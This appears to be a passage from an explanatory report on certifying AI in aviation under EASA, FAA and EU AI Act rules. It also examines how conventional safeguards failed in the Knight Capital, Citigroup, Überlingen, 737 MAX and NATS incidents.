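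Air traffic control centres also fall back on manual processing. A flight-data computer normally gives each controller the route, altitude and expected time of every flight. Without it, assistants enter the plans by hand and telephone the next centre about each handover. This is so slow that the 2023 failure of Britain's flight-planning system caused mass delays even though radar and radio kept working.

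Losing radar is more serious. Controllers must then separate aircraft by the positions and times that pilots report, with much wider gaps. On one route at one altitude, 96 aircraft an hour could in theory pass if they flew at 480 knots and five miles apart, but only six could pass with ten-minute gaps. Manual control is therefore a safe fallback only if the centre can reduce the traffic first.

If a centre cannot operate at all, its neighbours may take over its airspace. They need radar feeds, radio coverage and controllers who know the routes, none of which they can arrange at short notice, so international and EU rules require air traffic providers to prepare contingency plans. Neighbouring centres could not take over in this way during the nationwide fault of 13 November.

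Better planning software could make these fallbacks harder to use. Suppose an AI tool lets a centre raise its traffic from 40 flights an hour to 44, and manual methods can handle 25. When the computers fail, staff have to shed 19 flights an hour instead of 15, and they have had less practice working without the tool. This is an inference from how the fallbacks work, and there is no public evidence that SMART has had this effect. A regulator could address the problem by basing the traffic limit on what the centre can handle in its degraded mode, though this would cause some delays.

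### What drones do when they lose contact

When an airliner loses radio contact, its pilots set the transponder to a special code and follow a published procedure, so controllers know roughly where it will go. Drone designers aim for the same predictability. A small drone that loses its control link typically waits a few seconds for the signal to return, climbs to a preset height, flies back to its launch point and lands. A larger one may follow a stored route to a holding area, where controllers can keep other aircraft away from it.

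A geofence is a boundary in a drone's software that keeps the drone inside a permitted area or out of places such as airports. A drone with rotors can stop at the boundary and hover, but a fixed-wing drone has to turn before it gets there. At 20 metres a second and a 30-degree bank, the turn takes up about 70 metres. If the software needs two seconds to react, the drone covers another 40 metres, so the software has to start reacting at least 110 metres before the boundary.

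Drones generally need satellite navigation to return home and to stay within geofence limits. Jamming can therefore disable both functions, and it may also cut the control link. For flights near busy airspace or crowds, operators may add a separate device that stops the motors or releases a parachute. The drone then comes down within a short distance, which is safe only if nobody is underneath.

EU law already requires some of these features. Regulation 2019/945 requires drones in its C2 and C3 classes (up to 4 kg and 25 kg respectively) to warn the pilot about restricted airspace. If a drone loses its link, it must recover the link or end the flight predictably and in a way that limits the danger to others. Low-risk flights within the pilot's sight need no authorisation. To fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight, the operator generally needs authorisation and has to supply a risk assessment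 or follow a standard scenario.

The United States is still working on its equivalent. Part 107, the 2016 rule for small commercial drones, generally requires the remote pilot to keep the drone in sight. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* explains that operators need individual waivers to fly beyond that range. Part 107 does not require a geofence. DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, used to block flights near American airports but in January 2025 replaced the blocks with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

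The proposed Part 108 would make longer drone flights routine, with a company responsible for a largely automated fleet and people supervising it. Its most disputed provisions concern right of way. Under the August 2025 proposal, drones would give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position electronically, but would have right of way over many that do not. The pilot of a light aircraft without the equipment might have to avoid a drone that is hardly visible. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* reports that in January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on right of way and on detecting other aircraft, and that in July it sent a draft of the final rule for White House review. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the review was still going on in early December.

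### How severity sets the permitted probability

Approval of an aircraft system starts with a list of its functions and the ways each could fail. Engineers then rate the effect of each failure, and one piece of equipment can have failures in several categories. If an automatic landing system disconnects with a clear warning at 1,000 feet, the pilots can climb away, so the effect may be minor. But if it gives wrong guidance without warning at 50 feet in fog, the aircraft may crash.

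For large aircraft, American and European guidance sets a maximum probability for each category of failure. The category also determines the level of rigour required for the software. Most manufacturers meet that requirement by following DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators accept as a way of showing compliance.

| Worst effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
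|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter on its own |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major: significant loss of margin or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor: slight loss of margin | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No minimum |

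Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from accident records. They started with a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of these accidents to aircraft system failures, which gave one in ten million. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total among them. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 333 years to fly a billion hours, so it is unclear whether anyone can demonstrate that such a target has been met.

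Engineers usually reach these figures with duplicate equipment. If each of two channels fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if both channels depend on a shared power supply that fails once in a million hours, the combined system will fail a thousand times as often as the catastrophic limit allows, however good the channels are. The rules also require that no single failure, even an extremely unlikely one, can cause a catastrophic effect.

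The calculation depends on rating the severity of a failure correctly, which often requires guessing how people will respond. Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in the 737 MAX's flight control software, with fatal results. The same assumption will matter for any AI system that relies on a pilot or controller to catch its mistakes.

### Why trained networks do not fit DO-178C

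Software does not wear out. A design error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever certain inputs occur, so engineers have no simple way to give software a failure rate. Under DO-178C, developers instead follow a disciplined process. They write requirements, refine them until a programmer can turn them into code, and test the code against them. They also keep records that link each requirement to its code and tests, and the code back to its requirements. Code with no requirement is suspect because nobody has decided what it should do.

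Coverage measurements show what the tests missed. Suppose the code makes the aircraft start to level off if it is below 50 feet and either its main or its backup altimeter is valid. The three conditions have eight possible combinations. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which takes at least four well-chosen tests. If some code still has not run after the team has tested every requirement, a requirement or a test is missing, or the code should not be there.

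Neither method reveals much about a neural network. Its program is largely loops that multiply the inputs by learned numbers and add up the results, so one photograph of a runway can run every line. A developer could report full statement coverage after a single test without knowing whether the network recognises a wet runway at dusk. Tracing is similarly weak, because a requirement to "detect the runway from three miles away" traces to all five million learned numbers together.

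The industry accepted some time ago that engineers could not reliably use the existing standards for AI. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis from 2021, set out the reasons. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) calls the requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems. DO-178C still works for the ordinary code that runs the network, where errors can be just as dangerous, but the learned behaviour needs another kind of evidence.

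### EASA's proposal

EASA has described that evidence most fully. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels according to its relationship with the user.

| Level | What the AI does | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | No direct interaction |
| 1 | Supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decisions | Decides |
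| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically while working with a person | Oversees |
| 3 | Runs automated operations | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

SMART would probably be Level 1 on this scale, because it recommends changes that managers can refuse. A tool that rerouted flights unless a manager stopped it would be Level 2. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people can override Level 3A systems but not Level 3B systems.

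EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 as a notice of proposed amendment (NPA 2025-07), the usual first public draft. They cover systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. The requirements depend on both a system's level of authority and the harm its failure could do, so a system that only gives advice could still face strict requirements if pilots relied on it close to the ground.

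The framework centres on what EASA calls learning assurance, its counterpart to DO-178C's discipline. A company seeking approval for a camera system that finds the runway, for example, would first define the operational design domain, such as daylight approaches to paved runways from within three miles, in stated ranges of visibility and sun angle. It would then collect images that represent those conditions, check their labels, and keep separate sets for training, tuning and testing the model, because a network can do very well on images already used to develop it.

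After training, the developers measure the model's performance across the whole domain and test how it reacts to disturbances such as glare or a dirty lens. They then freeze the model and convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. The conversion needs its own tests, because a smaller computer may round the learned numbers and change some of the answers.

Showing that the data are representative is difficult. Five conditions with four ranges each give 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 images has fewer than ten per combination on average, with far more for common conditions than for rare ones. EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, on how to measure completeness and robustness. Developers still lack guidance on defining the domain, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which proposes a set of tables for this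 purpose.

EASA told Halldale that, for now, certified systems may not learn during operation. Developers would retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change process. Operators would have to monitor performance in service and detect deviations. The agency also plans initial limits on how critical a function AI may perform.

EASA says applicants would need to define a workable role for the human overseer, with training, alerts, a means of override and a way to recover, because simply putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. EASA applies similar reasoning to engineering tools. A tool may not need its own approval if someone independently checks all its output, but it does if people rely on that output unchecked.

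The general framework does not yet set out what an airline or control centre must do. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would connect it to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, on subjects from aircraft design and controller licensing to drones. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that as of September EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal.

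EASA's technical thinking is ahead of its rules. In June 2026 it published a draft concept paper (EASA, 2026) that extends its guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. By Mitchell's account, EASA expects no Level 2 or 3A system to gain approval before 2035 and puts Level 3B at 2050. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names systems that warn pilots of a possible runway overrun as a likely first application, followed by traffic detection.

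### Article 108 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to aviation only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that when the European Commission writes detailed rules on AI systems that are safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An aircraft manufacturer therefore deals with EASA under aviation law and does not need a separate approval under the AI Act.

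The instruction in Article 108 originally applied to the Commission's powers over aircraft design, air traffic management and drones. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, added the instruction to seven more articles, extending it to areas such as aircrew, flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The lawmakers described this as a technical correction.

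The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own duties. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components in products. Neither date directly obliges airlines or aircraft manufacturers to do anything, because the Act leaves the requirements for civil aviation, as for some other sectors, to sector law. The critical infrastructure entry mentions road traffic but not air traffic. The timing of EASA's second proposal and the resulting rules matters more for aviation.

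A change to the definition of a safety component may have larger effects. Under the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that solely assist users, optimise performance or make a service more efficient do not qualify. A runway overrun alert clearly has a safety function. A flow-planning tool whose supplier describes it as a way to cut delays might not, although a bad plan could overload a controller. EASA could still regulate such a tool under ordinary aviation law, so the gap in the AI Act's coverage may not be a gap in aviation safety.

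### The FAA's roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The agency wants to start with learned systems in less critical functions, build on existing safety processes and rely on industry standards where it can. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people and companies that design and use it.

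The roadmap imposes no duties, and the FAA does not appear to have followed it with a general proposal comparable to EASA's. The agency held a technical meeting on AI in August 2025. Companies that want approval for a learned component still have to negotiate the evidence case by case. The agency has been faster to use AI in its own work. Besides introducing SMART, it has used AI to improve its handling of drone waivers, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026). These are ground uses, which aircraft certification does not cover.

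Both regulators are waiting for a standard called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE, which produce many aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The standard is meant to give applicants a process for machine learning that regulators can recognise, roughly as DO-178C does for conventional code. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA's August meeting, gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

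The standard does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists companion documents with target dates as late as June 2027. One is an analysis of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning, so the first edition probably will not fully cover systems trained that way. Even after publication, regulators would still have to accept the standard, and applicants would have to learn what counts as enough data.

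### The designs these rules favour

For the next few years, the easiest learned component to approve will probably be a frozen model that advises a person and has conventional software as a backup. Existing rules already favor having that backup. If a network's wrong guidance could crash an aircraft by itself, the network would have to meet Level A, and there is no accepted way to show that it does. Designers can add an independent conventional system that checks the guidance and takes over when it looks wrong. If that system meets Level A, ARP4754B, the standard for developing whole aircraft systems, may allow a lower level for the network, though no lower than C. Run-time assurance builds on the same idea.

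There are good reasons for this caution. Tests on a frozen model remain relevant as long as conditions stay the same, and investigators can run the same version again after an accident. If every aircraft learned separately, a fleet of 500 would soon have 500 different models. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority. It worries that a system may stop responding at the edge of its design domain, or produce a false answer without alerting the crew. Because airliners are already very safe, a new system could reduce safety far more than it could improve it.

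The opposing argument is that rejecting a new system also does harm if the system would have saved lives. Certification examines the harm that equipment could do by failing. EASA itself says that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. Limiting a system to advice also loses much of its benefit when the person cannot respond. Garmin's Autoland, which can land a light aircraft after its pilot collapses, and the automatic ground collision avoidance system on some fighter jets both act without waiting for a pilot. They use conventional software, so they are better evidence for giving automation authority than for using machine learning.

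Freezing a model also has drawbacks. If an update that fixes a known weakness takes a year to approve, every aircraft using the model keeps that weakness for the year. Strict rules for certified equipment may also push developers towards planning software and tablet apps, which regulators examine less closely even though people may rely on their output just as much.

The two cases differ mainly over how people will behave once they have the system. For example, a camera might warn the pilot of a light aircraft about traffic without transponders. If pilots alone spot half of that traffic in time, and the camera detects 90%, the share missed by both falls from 50% to 5%, assuming that pilots keep looking out as before and that their misses and the camera's are independent. If pilots grow complacent and spot only 20%, the share missed is still only 8%. But in low sun, which is outside its design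 domain, the camera might detect only 30%. Complacent pilots and the camera would then together miss 56% of the traffic, compared with 50% for pilots without a camera.

The invented figures suggest approving the camera, provided that it reliably warns the pilot when the sun is too low. Under a ban, pilots would miss half the traffic in every kind of light. The case for replacing TCAS on airliners with a learned system is much weaker, because airliners already have a good conventional system. Regulators can already make this distinction. Since 2016 the FAA has had a simpler approval route for equipment that improves safety, is not mandatory and would do little harm if it failed, and small aircraft generally face less demanding targets than airliners. A learned traffic warning could use a similar route, but its developer would have to show how pilots behave after months of relying on it, which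 can't be learned from code coverage or a set of test images.

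## What investigations of failed safeguards found

After a serious safeguard failure, official investigators work out which control should have acted and why it did not. Their reports on trading and aviation describe five kinds of failure: firms with no way to stop their orders, warnings that people could dismiss, two authorities giving opposite commands, backups that failed along with the main system, and safe stops that caused harm. All the cases in this section involved conventional automation.

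### Orders that nobody could stop

In 2012, Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. On 1 August, the New York Stock Exchange launched a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had updated its order router to take part. The router received parent orders from the firm's other systems and split them into child orders for the exchanges.

According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight meant the new code to replace a function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router's code, which left Power Peg with nothing to stop it, and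 did not retest the function.

In the last days of July, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying over the new code, and nobody checked the work. From about 8.01 am on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30.

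Seven servers then handled their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for every parent order it received, however many shares had already traded. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight ended up with a net $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and net short positions of $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on them.

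Most of Knight's checks for erroneous orders came before the router, but the error arose inside it. A price limit of 9.5% did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to the sending of orders. If the positions built up evenly, they passed the limit in about one second.

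Senior staff could see the positions growing on Knight's main risk screen, but the screen gave no alerts, did not show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system. One of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically at a loss limit, so the firm knew how to build such a control but had not added one to the router.

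The Market Access Rule had been in force for a year, so the case showed a failure to comply more than a gap in the law. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it released software, responded to incidents and linked its firm-wide limits to its orders. The SEC also criticised Knight's response to a mistake in October 2011, when one of its desks used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

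### Warnings that a trader could dismiss

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares as a hedge. The trader typed 58 million into the order system's box for the number of units of a share index, instead of the box for the basket's value. At about $7,684 a unit, this created an instruction to sell $444 billion of shares.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the figures for what happened to the basket inside the firm.

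| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by the algorithmic trading system | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

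The hard blocks applied only to individual stocks. They rejected any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed the largest orders in the basket and let the rest through. Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Its New York desk had used one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have stopped every order.

The trader had several chances to notice the mistake. One field normally showed the basket's value, but its price feed was unavailable, so the software substituted a price of minus one. The field therefore read minus 58,000,000, the number the trader expected. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 at a time. The warning about the whole basket gave no value because market data were missing. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click, then clicked OK on a final box that showed the correct value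 of what remained of the basket, about $196 billion.

In its *Final Notice* (2024), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, attributes 65 of the 711 warnings to hard blocks. These needed no decision from the trader, because the system had already cancelled the orders, but they appeared in the same list as the hundreds of warnings that did need one.

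The monitoring staff did not catch the error either. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not react to 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. Selling began just before 8.57, and within five minutes an index of European shares outside Britain was more than 4% below its previous close. The trader found the mistake at 9.07, on seeing an $800 million short position where there should have been a long one, and needed several attempts to cancel the basket. The second team raised the matter by email at 9.31, some 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later.

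Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million. The firm sold only 0.3% of the shares in the basket as entered, but that was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Luck as well as the controls limited the sales, because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread them over the day. Most of the $24.6 billion that the controls had not blocked was therefore still unsold when the trader cancelled the order.

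One control suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards, so the control had been weaker than it needed to be for two years. The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems individually but not how orders flowed through all of them, and that supervisors had repeatedly criticised its trading controls since 2018.

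Within two weeks Citigroup restored the 5% threshold, cut the limit on a single order to $250 million, blocked orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume and set a $4 billion basket limit for London. These controls would stop a repeat of the same error but not necessarily a smaller one. For example, a trader could enter a $3.9 billion basket, 67 times the size intended, spread evenly over 349 stocks, so that each order is worth about $11 million. If all the stocks trade heavily, the basket passes every hard limit and triggers only the soft warnings.

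### Opposite commands over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The Swiss control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found that one controller was handling all of the centre's traffic at two workstations. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had allowed on quiet nights for years.

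Technicians' work on the radar system had disabled the on-screen conflict warning, and the display did not indicate this to the controller. The work had also cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup telephone system had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe received a conflict warning about two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich, but could not get through. An audible alarm sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it.

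| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| About 35 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not take it in |
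| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew had already started to descend when TCAS commanded them to climb. The copilot pointed this out, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft's operations manual partly supported the instructor's choice, since it gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. But the instructor overlooked the likelihood that TCAS was giving the other crew the opposite command. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

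The controller's instruction would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The BFU found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. Three months after the accident, it recommended the rule that now applies, under which pilots follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction.

BFU also asked for at least two controllers on duty, a visible sign when conflict warnings are unavailable, and a data link to show controllers which advisories pilots have received. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management. Engineers later made TCAS better at reversing a command when one crew does the opposite of what it was told.

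The clearer rule did not completely solve the problem. Squawk7777 (2013), a member of a pilots' forum, summarized a Swiss investigation into a near collision close to Bern in June 2011. One crew followed its advisories at first, then went back to following the controller. The aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. The summary is second-hand, but it fits what happened in 2002 and suggests that a crew under pressure may still trust a human voice over a machine.

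### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be flying at too steep an angle to the air. It took that angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, and the aircraft then crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar false reading, killing 157 people.

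Boeing expected pilots to be the safeguard against unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software. It rated such an activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about three seconds. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor.

In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the tests behind this assumption. Boeing had moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, in a simulator and watched how pilots reacted, but it had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause the movement. In the accidents, that fault also triggered the stall warning that shakes the captain's control column, along with airspeed and altitude warnings, and pilots had to work out which of these mattered. Before the Lion Air crash,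 the flight manuals did not explain MCAS.

A single bad sensor therefore triggered the wrong command and also hampered the crew who were meant to correct it. This is a common-cause failure, even though the backup was a crew and not a second computer. Congressional investigators later found that, in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic.

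Pilots could sometimes save the aircraft. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used the same switches, but at their speed the forces on the tail were too great to move the stabiliser by hand. They restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

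American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. The revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack is too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Airlines also had to train their pilots in simulators. MCAS can now fail safe because the aircraft can fly without it.

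### Backups that failed with the main system

NATS, which runs Britain's high-altitude air traffic control, uses a system called FPRSA-R to turn incoming flight plans into data for controllers. On 28 August 2023 the system received a plan containing two waypoints with the same name, both outside UK airspace, as Airport Industry-News described in *UK Civil Aviation Authority to Review of NATS Technical Failure*. The flight was going from Los Angeles to Paris, and the waypoints were in North Dakota and northern France.

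While working out the British part of the route, the software matched the wrong waypoint and reached a contradiction. It shut down, as designed, to avoid giving controllers wrong data. The backup then took over, ran the same software on the same flight plan, and shut down too. This all took less than 20 seconds. A backup that runs the same software protects against a broken computer but not against an input the software cannot handle.

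NATS had stored about four hours of flight plans, so the failure did not cause immediate danger. Staff had to run the service manually on a holiday Monday, according to ADS's *CAA to launch independent review of NATS technical issue* (2023). An engineer on site began checks at once. Newswav's *Engineer's password problem contributed to air traffic control failure* (2024) reports that staff contacted a more senior engineer 34 minutes later, who could not connect remotely because the system could not readily verify the login. Staff did not ask the manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure.

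Airlines cancelled over 1,500 flights. The disruption affected an estimated 700,000 passengers, according to Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*. Airport Technology's *Report reveals cause of UK's air traffic control outage* says that NATS added filters to keep similar flight plans out of the system and asked the manufacturer for a permanent software change. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) appointed an independent panel, whose findings are in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

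A backup can fail in the same way when it shares data with the main system. In January 2023 the FAA halted all departures for about 90 minutes after its system for sending safety notices to pilots failed. Technicians had switched to the backup, but it was reading the same damaged file, a person familiar with the review said in Fortune's *FAA says computer failure that grounded thousands of flights was caused by 2 contractors* (2023).

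In September 2025, two cut fibre cables took out the main and secondary communications lines serving the airports at Dallas. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reported that the FAA blamed its contractor L3Harris for not making sure that the backups worked.

The same thing happened in the northeast a year later, on 21 September 2026, when both fibre paths serving the Philadelphia facility that handles Newark's traffic were out of use at once. The FAA had given the facility two separate fibre paths and a temporary satellite backup after outages in 2025, according to AVweb's *Telecom Failure Disrupts Northeast Air Traffic*. The first accounts, such as Khaleej Times' *Thousands of US flights disrupted as telecom line outage hit airports* (2026), reported that the main circuit failed and the FAA then discovered that a construction crew had cut the backup.

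Two days later the FAA gave a different sequence, reported in The Straits Times' *US FAA says error messages in telecommunications circuit prompted shift to backup*. The main circuit had produced error messages on 20 September, so the agency had moved its traffic to the backup line so that L3Harris could look for the fault. The crew cut that line the next day. If this account is right, the backup was working and had not been neglected, but the facility had no other fibre line to fall back on while using it. About 9,500 flights were late or cancelled. It is unclear why the satellite link did not take over.

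The nationwide ground stop of 13 November 2026 also involved a backup line. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports the explanation the head of the FAA gave Congress on 1 December. An L3Harris technician was installing a router in Arkansas without knowing that the main fibre line there was defective. The installation sent excessive traffic through a backup copper line, and older equipment elsewhere became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The disturbance reached 17 of the 22 high-altitude control centres, although early reports said it reached all of them.

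According to the FAA's account so far, a connection meant to add resilience instead spread a local fault across the country. The FAA has since switched off the function concerned on more than 60 other routers and suspended further installations. Its account may still change. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, and on 2 December the transportation secretary asked for an independent investigation of the contractor.

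### Safe stops that did harm

The British failure harmed no aircraft, so in that narrow sense the fail-safe worked. It also stranded hundreds of thousands of people over one flight plan, after the system had processed some 15 million others without this problem. The designers had treated an input that the software could not interpret as a reason to distrust the whole system. The system needed only to set that plan aside for a person to examine and continue with the next one.

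Citigroup's hard blocks, by contrast, stopped too little. They removed the 58 largest orders and let the other 291 continue, although all 349 came from the same typing error. A designer can decide how much to stop by asking whether one bad item makes the others suspect. One bad order does cast doubt on the rest of a basket that one person has just entered. Flight plans from different airlines are mostly independent, so one strange plan is little reason to doubt the others unless many strange plans begin to arrive.

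The PRA's notice also describes a smaller trading incident. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to move its holding of 3.5 million shares by buying and selling them simultaneously at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and resent it. An order for 2 million shares entered the closing auction with no matching sale and pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

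The exchange's limit had worked correctly, and the loss came from restarting only one of two paired orders after both had been stopped. A firm that tests its kill switch should therefore also test what staff do next, in particular whether they can see which stopped orders belong together.

### What the reports leave out

Investigators seldom examine safeguards that work. Suppose one broker's order check catches 9,999 of every 10,000 wrong orders, and another's catches nine of every ten. If each misses one costly order, regulators publish a report on each broker, and the two reports look much the same. Case reports can show how a control fails, but not how often it fails or which of two designs is better. The Citigroup notices are unusual because they record how much the working controls stopped, but regulators issued them only because other controls failed.

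Smaller failures are also missing from the record. Knight's loss of $7.5 million from test data and Citigroup's $2.7 million loss in 2018 appear in official documents as background to much larger incidents. Other firms have presumably had similar losses that no regulator has publicly described. Aviation's record is more complete because its investigators also examine near misses, such as the one at Bern.

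The purpose of an investigation affects what it finds. BFU's task was to prevent future accidents, and German law barred it from assigning blame, so it could examine staffing, telephones and contradictory rules as closely as the actions of the Tupolev's crew. The SEC, the FCA and the PRA had to establish that a firm had broken a rule, which directs attention to the controls the firm lacked. Both firms settled, so no court tested the evidence, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

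In hindsight, missing controls tend to look decisive. The SEC wrote that a simple double-check of the software release "could have" prevented Knight's loss. It probably could have, but a second technician might also have missed the eighth server, and one case report is not enough to estimate how often that would happen. The FCA's claim about a basket limit is stronger, because the $444 billion basket was far above the $4 billion limit and the system would have applied the limit without relying on anyone to notice the error.

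### No published case with a learned component

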